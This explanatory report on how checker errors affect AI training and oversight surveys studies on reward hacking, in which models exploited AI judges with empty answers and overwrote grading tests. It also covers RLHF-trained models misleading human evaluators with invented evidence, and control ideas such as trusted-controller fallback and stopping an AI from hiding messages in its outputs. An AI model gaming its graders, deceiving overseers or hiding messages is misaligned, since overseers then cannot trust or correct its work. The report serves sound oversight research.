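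The weak tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 points but did almost no harm. On new tasks, models trained on the extended tests scored only 0.2 points higher than models trained on the weak ones, and a gap above 0.75 points is unlikely given the data. The share of accepted programs that failed the extended tests didn't grow, even when Zhang doubled the length of training.

These errors were systematic, since the same wrong program passed every time. But each task had its own gap, and the models found no trick that worked across tasks. In the largest category of errors, all 55 wrong programs were different. The untrained model already made the same mistakes, and training didn't make them more common. Two other models of similar size gave similar results.

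Weak tests did more damage in *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025), which describes two experiments in training a model to write code. Adding problems whose tests accepted wrong programs made accuracy drop suddenly partway through training. Adding problems whose faulty tests rejected correct programs made the model stop improving early, possibly because it abandoned correct algorithms. False acceptances were again worse, but false rejections did more than cause a delay.

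AI judges provide the clearest natural cases of exploitation. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, the judge tended to approve answers that began by announcing some reasoning, and 94% of the model's outputs ended up as just the words "Thought Process:". In another, five of ten runs collapsed, mostly because the model learned to give empty answers, which the judge accepted. Plesner and colleagues saw a milder case of exploitation when they replaced their unit tests with a 4-billion-parameter judge. The judge's rewards kept rising while the model's real score peaked at 70% and then declined. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the score reached 87%.

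Naturally occurring false rejections did less harm in the studies that measured them. Correcting the false rejections of a rule-based mathematics checker raised a model's final score from 51.8 to 54.5. Mistakes in an answer key cause both errors, because the checker then accepts a wrong answer and rejects the right one. Zhu and Kang replaced right answers in the key with a model's own wrong ones. Accuracy fell by 1.5 points when they replaced a tenth of the key and by 9.8 points when they replaced all of it.

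Gupta and Joshi conclude from their 58 studies that the harm an error does depends less on how often it occurs than on whether the model can find and reproduce it. This explains most of the apparent contradictions. Zhang's weak tests had a substantial α, but the model couldn't exploit it. The judge that accepted empty answers had one simple flaw that worked on every problem.

However, the evidence comes from a narrow range of models. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family, and few trained a model with more than 32 billion parameters. Most of the tasks were mathematical, and several important results rest on a single run. Some Qwen results are also hard to interpret, because Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 when its rewards were random, compared with 29.1 points when they were correct. Random rewards have J = 0, so the model should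 have learned nothing. One explanation is that it had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of each problem, it could reproduce the rest word for word more than half the time.

Egashira and colleagues repeated their main experiment on a 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo and got the same pattern of delays, plateaus and collapse. It isn't clear how much further the results extend. A more capable model can earn more of its rewards with correct answers, so it gains less from false acceptances, but it can also produce triggers that a weaker model would never come across. When models could overwrite the tests that graded them, only two of eight small models learned to do so from reinforcement learning alone.

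## The case that false acceptance is the worse error

In training, the most damaging errors were false acceptances that a model could learn to trigger. A similar argument applies to AI systems in use, especially systems more able than the people who oversee them. It has four premises:

1. A more able producer finds more of the wrong outputs that the checker would accept.
2. Once the checker has accepted a wrong output, the overseer has no other way to notice the mistake.
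3. A false rejection costs only a lost or repeated output.
4. Some false acceptances do harm that nobody can undo.

If all four are true, soundness should come first. The overseer should push α as close to zero as possible and tolerate whatever β results, much as the Kernel Arena does in its ranking.

### Stronger producers, same checker

In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) measured how a checker's mistakes change with the producer. They had each of 15 language models, from a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model to GPT-4o, check answers from all 15. The questions included 2,347 mathematics problems, 1,196 college-level knowledge questions and 901 reasoning puzzles. Each producer answered every question 64 times, and the checkers judged eight of those answers, half of them wrong where possible. A checker saw the question and the answer but no answer key, and wrote out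 its reasoning before giving a verdict.

To compare producers fairly, Zhou and colleagues measured false acceptances only on questions that every producer had got wrong at least once. On mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 32% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B, a weak producer, and 83% of those from Qwen3-32B, a strong one. With these values of α, even if the checker never rejected a right answer, its acceptance would multiply the odds that an answer is right by about 3 for the weak producer and by only 1.2 for the strong one. The same trend appeared in all three subjects and with nearly every checker, including two that reasoned at length before giving a verdict.

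The likely reason is that weak models make obvious mistakes. Their wrong answers often contradict themselves, contain arithmetic errors or stop without a result, and these faults became rarer as the models got stronger. A strong model is more likely to overlook a case early on and then reason consistently from that mistake, so the solution reads well.

False rejections depended mainly on the difficulty of the question. Zhou and colleagues ranked the questions by how often the 15 models got them right and divided them into quarters. With GPT-4o as the checker, false rejections rose from 0.6% of right answers in the easiest quarter to 49% in the hardest. Checkers tend to solve the problem themselves and compare results, which doesn't work when they can't solve it. On hard problems, the checker's own solution contained a mistake in 39% of the false rejections. Difficulty had no consistent effect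 on α for most checkers.

The 83% and 49% figures suggest that checking without an answer key works worst for strong producers and hard problems, which is where an overseer most needs it. The figures come from different checkers, so they don't show that any single checker has both faults.

GPT-4o's advantage as a checker over the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B shrank as the producers got stronger. With a strong producer, discarding the answers that either checker rejected raised accuracy by at most about ten points. A good checker was more useful when paired with a weaker producer. On 181 fairly easy mathematics problems, Gemma2-27B was 10.3 points more accurate than Gemma2-9B, but only 2.5 points more accurate after GPT-4o had filtered both models' answers.

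This is good evidence that α rises with the producer's ability, but 83% may be too high. If the answer key for a question is wrong, every producer appears to fail that question, so it always stays in the comparison. A strong model's answer may well be correct even though it is marked wrong, and the checker may be right to accept it.

As in Iyengar's data, a higher α doesn't necessarily lead to more false acceptances, because a strong producer makes fewer mistakes. But that advantage disappears if the overseer gives the stronger system harder work, as people usually do.

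The producers in this experiment weren't trying to get wrong answers accepted, but some models do try. Gupta and Joshi cite a test of 13 leading models on tasks with automatic graders, in which the rate of exploiting the grader ranged from zero to 22.3%. Ability doesn't fully explain that difference, and training probably accounts for much of it.

### When the checkers are people

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training a model for human approval makes people worse at checking its answers. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually trains a model to write answers that score well with a reward model, which imitates human ratings.

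In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. The 35 freelancers who judged the answers had three minutes for each. In the other task, the model wrote programs. Ten students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own tests. In a pilot study, people had written only about two simple tests per program, so Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests of each problem.

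Training barely changed how often the models were right, but people accepted many more of their wrong answers. On the story questions, α rose from 41% to 65% with a reward model built for the task, and from 47% to 70% with one based on general preferences. On the programming problems, it rose by 18 points. The models had learned to invent evidence or cherry-pick it from the stories, and to write programs that were hard to read but passed the tests people tried.

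In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found serious problems in the code behind this result, which had looked like strong evidence that ordinary training teaches models to mislead people. The training program cut the stories from an average of about 5,000 tokens to 482. According to GPT-4o, the remaining text was not enough to answer the question in 86–88% of cases. The reward model received none of the story, so it could reward an argument only for sounding right. When they reran the original training, the model ended up choosing the same letter about 98% of the time.

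Chandna and colleagues repeated the version with the general reward model, using a newer producer that could fit the whole story in its input. They also showed the reward model the story and let the producer reason before answering. This time, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they cut the stories short and hid them from the reward model again, accuracy stayed close to chance, although it didn't fall as the reward rose. They didn't repeat the tests on people. In the programming task, the experiment's code had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, but they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect.

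*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, includes a reply from the original team. They say that many developers' training programs cut off long inputs, and that they hid the story from the reward model on purpose, to imitate people who have no time to check a long document.

The measurement on people still stands, since they accepted more wrong answers from the trained models. But the story experiment provides little evidence about ordinary training, because the producer usually couldn't have found the right answer. An overseer of advanced AI has the opposite problem, in which the producer knows the answer and the checker can't tell whether it is right. Neither team tested that combination. The original team withheld most of the story from both the producer and the reward model, and Chandna and colleagues either did the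 same or gave the story to both.

### Finding out later

People often discover a wrong output even after the checker has accepted it. The program crashes, or somebody tries to build on the result and can't. Mathematicians found the error in OpenAI's proof for problem 2 of First Proof by reading it, and the false proof about the Collatz conjecture lasted three days. If the critique is right, Wen and colleagues' paper is another example. It had passed peer review at ICLR, and Chandna and colleagues found the problems only because they wanted to use its code for a follow-up study.

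So an overseer can sometimes notice a mistake later that the checker missed, but only if somebody uses the output and the mistake has visible effects. A program with a security hole can work perfectly for years until somebody exploits it.

A check can find such a mistake earlier if it is really independent. Kohli's nine AI judges were worth about two independent ones, and Zhou and colleagues found that even a much larger model adds little as a checker when the producer is strong. A different kind of check is more promising, such as running a program on new inputs instead of asking another model to read it.

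Random audits are another option. Suppose experts who never make mistakes examine 2% of accepted outputs, chosen at random. If the checker has let through 100 wrong outputs, the experts have an 87% chance of finding at least one. If it has let through only one, they have a 2% chance of finding it. Such audits are a good way to measure the error rate of a checker that often fails, but they are unlikely to prevent a rare disaster.

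False rejections are often even harder to notice. A human author may appeal a rejection or publish elsewhere, but most AI systems produce another output. Nobody looks at the rejected one again. An overseer who hears only about false acceptances is likely to keep making the checker stricter, even after it has started rejecting most good work.

### What a rejection costs

If a checker wrongly rejects an output, the producer can usually try again, but each new attempt is another chance for the checker to accept a wrong output.

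This is easiest to see when the producer can't do the task at all, so any output that passes is wrong. With α = 0.1%, a wrong output has a one in 1,000 chance of passing. If the producer makes 1,000 independent attempts, the chance that at least one passes is 63%. To keep that chance below 1%, the overseer would need an α of about 0.001%, or one in 100,000.

A producer that learns from its rejections gets wrong work accepted more often than it would by chance. In the SWE-bench Verified audit that Gupta and Joshi cite, an automated search got a wrong patch past the tests on 18.4% of tasks when it had one attempt at each, and on 28.5% when it could keep revising.

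Rejections are therefore harmless only if α is zero or the overseer limits the number of attempts. A stricter checker isn't necessarily safer. If it rejects more right outputs but no more wrong ones, the producer needs more attempts, and the resampling formula implies that the output that finally passes is more likely to be wrong. Reducing completeness can make the accepted output safer only if it also lowers α.

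A false rejection can also do much more harm than forcing another attempt. People want AI systems more capable than themselves for problems they can't solve, and on those problems GPT-4o rejected about half of the right answers. If the producer finds the right treatment for a patient and the checker rejects it every time, the patient goes without it.

### Harm that nobody can undo

Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *AGI Ruin* states an extreme version of the last premise, that with advanced AI "failing on the first really dangerous try is fatal". If so, discovering the mistake later is worthless, because nobody will be left to learn from it.

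Under the rule from the discussion of costs, if a false acceptance does a million times as much harm as a false rejection, accepting an output is worthwhile only if it is at least 99.9999% likely to be right. If the producer is right half the time, α has to be below one in a million. To establish that with 95% confidence, an overseer would need to test the checker on about three million wrong outputs and see it reject every one. Even then, the result would hold only for producers that make the kinds of mistakes tested.

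Most AI output is far less dangerous than this. A programmer can undo a faulty change to a website in minutes, and OpenAI could retract three papers after finding a sign error. In such cases, a checker that rejects half the good work to avoid a few mistakes would usually do more harm than good.

The danger of a false acceptance depends more on the step being checked than on the field. A program that an AI has written can't do much damage in an isolated test environment, but it can once it controls a power station. A design for a DNA molecule is harmless until a machine makes the molecule. The overseer can use an ordinary checker for the early steps, where mistakes do little harm, and a very strict one for the step that nobody can reverse.

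Refusing to act can do permanent harm as well. If the checker in a self-driving car rejects every manoeuvre at motorway speed, the car keeps moving and still needs something safe to do.

### Guaranteed safe AI

The most ambitious programme along these lines is guaranteed safe AI. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, set it out in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). They argue that testing alone can't justify enough confidence in a dangerous system, because testers may miss a fault that an attacker or a more capable AI later finds. For example, OpenAI tested ChatGPT's safeguards for months, but users got around them within a day of its release.

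Dalrymple and colleagues want developers to provide a quantitative guarantee instead, as makers of aircraft and nuclear power plants have to do. The guarantee comes from three components:

- **World model:** "a mathematical description of how the AI system affects the outside world", including what is uncertain about it.
- **Safety specification:** "a mathematical description of what effects are acceptable".
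- **Verifier:** a program that provides a proof, which others can check, that the AI meets the specification according to the world model.

The guarantee can be an upper limit on the probability of harm instead of a proof that nothing can go wrong. The limit is sound if the true probability is never higher. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from 0 to 10, with ad hoc testing at level 1, a sound limit at level 9, and a proof short enough for people to read and check at level 10. They consider only levels 8 to 10 strong enough.

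The programme gives up completeness in several places. A specification can require a condition that is sufficient for safety but not necessary, such as that the AI has no incentive to influence the outside world. Many harmless systems would fail it. The world model can also be deliberately pessimistic. Nobody can predict exactly what a person will do, so the model can include a range of possible behaviours, and the verifier then has to show that the system is safe for every one of them. A wider range is more likely to include what people actually do, but it also makes the verifier reject more plans that would have been safe.

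For a self-driving car, the world model would cover other vehicles, pedestrians, roads and weather, and the specification would be a set of driving rules in order of priority. While the car drives, monitors would check whether conditions still match the model. If they don't, the car would switch to a backup system that has fewer rules to satisfy and makes weaker assumptions about its surroundings.

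The verifier once looked like the least practical part, because formal proofs took experts years. Dalrymple and colleagues expected AI to do most of that work, and they were largely right. AI systems now write formal proofs millions of lines long. The world model and the specification are still difficult, because someone has to decide whether they match reality.

### Is a proof about a model worth having?

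Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used tool for testing software, objects to this dependence on a model. Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, says of the three components that "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit". The proof is reassuring only if somebody has first shown that the world model is accurate enough. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend the time asking directly what could go wrong and why.

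One of Hatfield-Dodds's examples is a proposal for machines that make DNA, by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, who also co-wrote the 2024 paper. As Hatfield-Dodds describes it, the machine would have to prove that a sequence is safe for humans before making it. Nobody knows enough biology to prove that. Scientists don't even know what much of the RNA in the human body does.

The 2024 paper had already answered the general objection in three ways. The first is that the guarantee can include doubts about the model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and the verifier has proved that the system is safe for n steps according to the model, then the system is safe in reality with probability at least (1−ε)ⁿ. For 1,000 steps, this lower bound is about 90% when ε = 0.01%, but only 37% when ε = 0.1%. A long guarantee is therefore worth much only if the model is extremely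 good and ε is known.

Their second answer is that an AI can be a serious danger only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, which requires a world predictable enough to model. This is reasonable, but it only shows that a good model is possible. The AI might have one that its overseers can neither read nor check.

Finally, Dalrymple and colleagues point out that every approach to safety depends on beliefs about the world that may be false. A formal model at least makes those beliefs explicit, so others can look for mistakes in them. This is probably their best answer, though it supports writing assumptions down, not calling the result guaranteed.

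Nora Ammann, another of the paper's co-authors, says in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) that the world model has to be sound but not complete. The model can leave things out, but whatever it includes must be true. A model that includes only the claim that the temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be sound without predicting the temperature, and that claim may be all a safety proof needs.

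Ammann applies this to viruses. Predicting exactly how a virus will affect a person is hopeless. To show that it can't infect people, Ammann argues, it is enough to compare each of its proteins with each protein on the surface of human cells and show that no pair would let it in. This rule would also forbid some helpful gene therapies, which Ammann accepts. (It would do nothing about other dangers, such as a gene for a toxin, which would need rules of their own.)

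Ammann also suggests verifying something easier than safety. A powerful AI controls the system, and a simpler, trusted controller stands by. The verifier only has to show that the trusted controller could still bring the system back to safety after the AI's next couple of steps. If it can't show this, the trusted controller takes over. The AI can then make any mistake the trusted controller can correct, and a false rejection leads to a period of less capable control.

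Ammann also proposes a defence against an AI that hides messages or other unwanted effects in its choice among several correct solutions. The AI would have to prove that its solution is correct and that no other exists, so it could only give that solution or decline. This rule is very strict because most practical problems have more than one good solution. Ammann therefore also suggests a weaker version that only limits how much choice the AI has.

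In a comment on Ammann's reply, Hatfield-Dodds called it "risible" to claim that people can build sound models precise enough to be useful. A model that allows for almost anything is sound, but a verifier that relies on it can't prove that any plan is safe, so it rejects them all. Hatfield-Dodds liked the idea of monitoring systems while they are in use, but thought monitoring would be pointless if the guarantee were real.

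The remark about monitoring is less convincing. The proof assumes the model is right, and the monitor checks for signs that it isn't, so it makes sense to have both. The doubt about useful models is more serious. To settle it, somebody has to build a model for a real system and show that it lets enough useful plans through.

Omohundro replied separately that the proposal was for a biosafety board to list the permitted sequences and for the DNA machines to refuse to make anything else. The machines were never meant to work out which sequences are safe. Checking whether a sequence is on a list requires no biology, and the only false acceptances would be the board's mistakes, provided that nobody can tamper with the machine. But the machine would reject every new sequence until the board approved it, including those that researchers most want to make.

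Hatfield-Dodds also complains that advocates justify the programme by the dangers of today's general AI systems, but defend its feasibility with examples from narrow, well-understood fields. Ammann largely concedes the point about feasibility, saying that the approach suits electricity grids, supply chains and critical software, but not chatbots, because nobody can formally specify what makes a conversation safe. Ammann still expects it to help with general AI systems, by keeping them from direct contact with people and by securing the infrastructure they might attack. To check a chatbot's advice, an overseer has to rely on checkers that sometimes accept a wrong answer.
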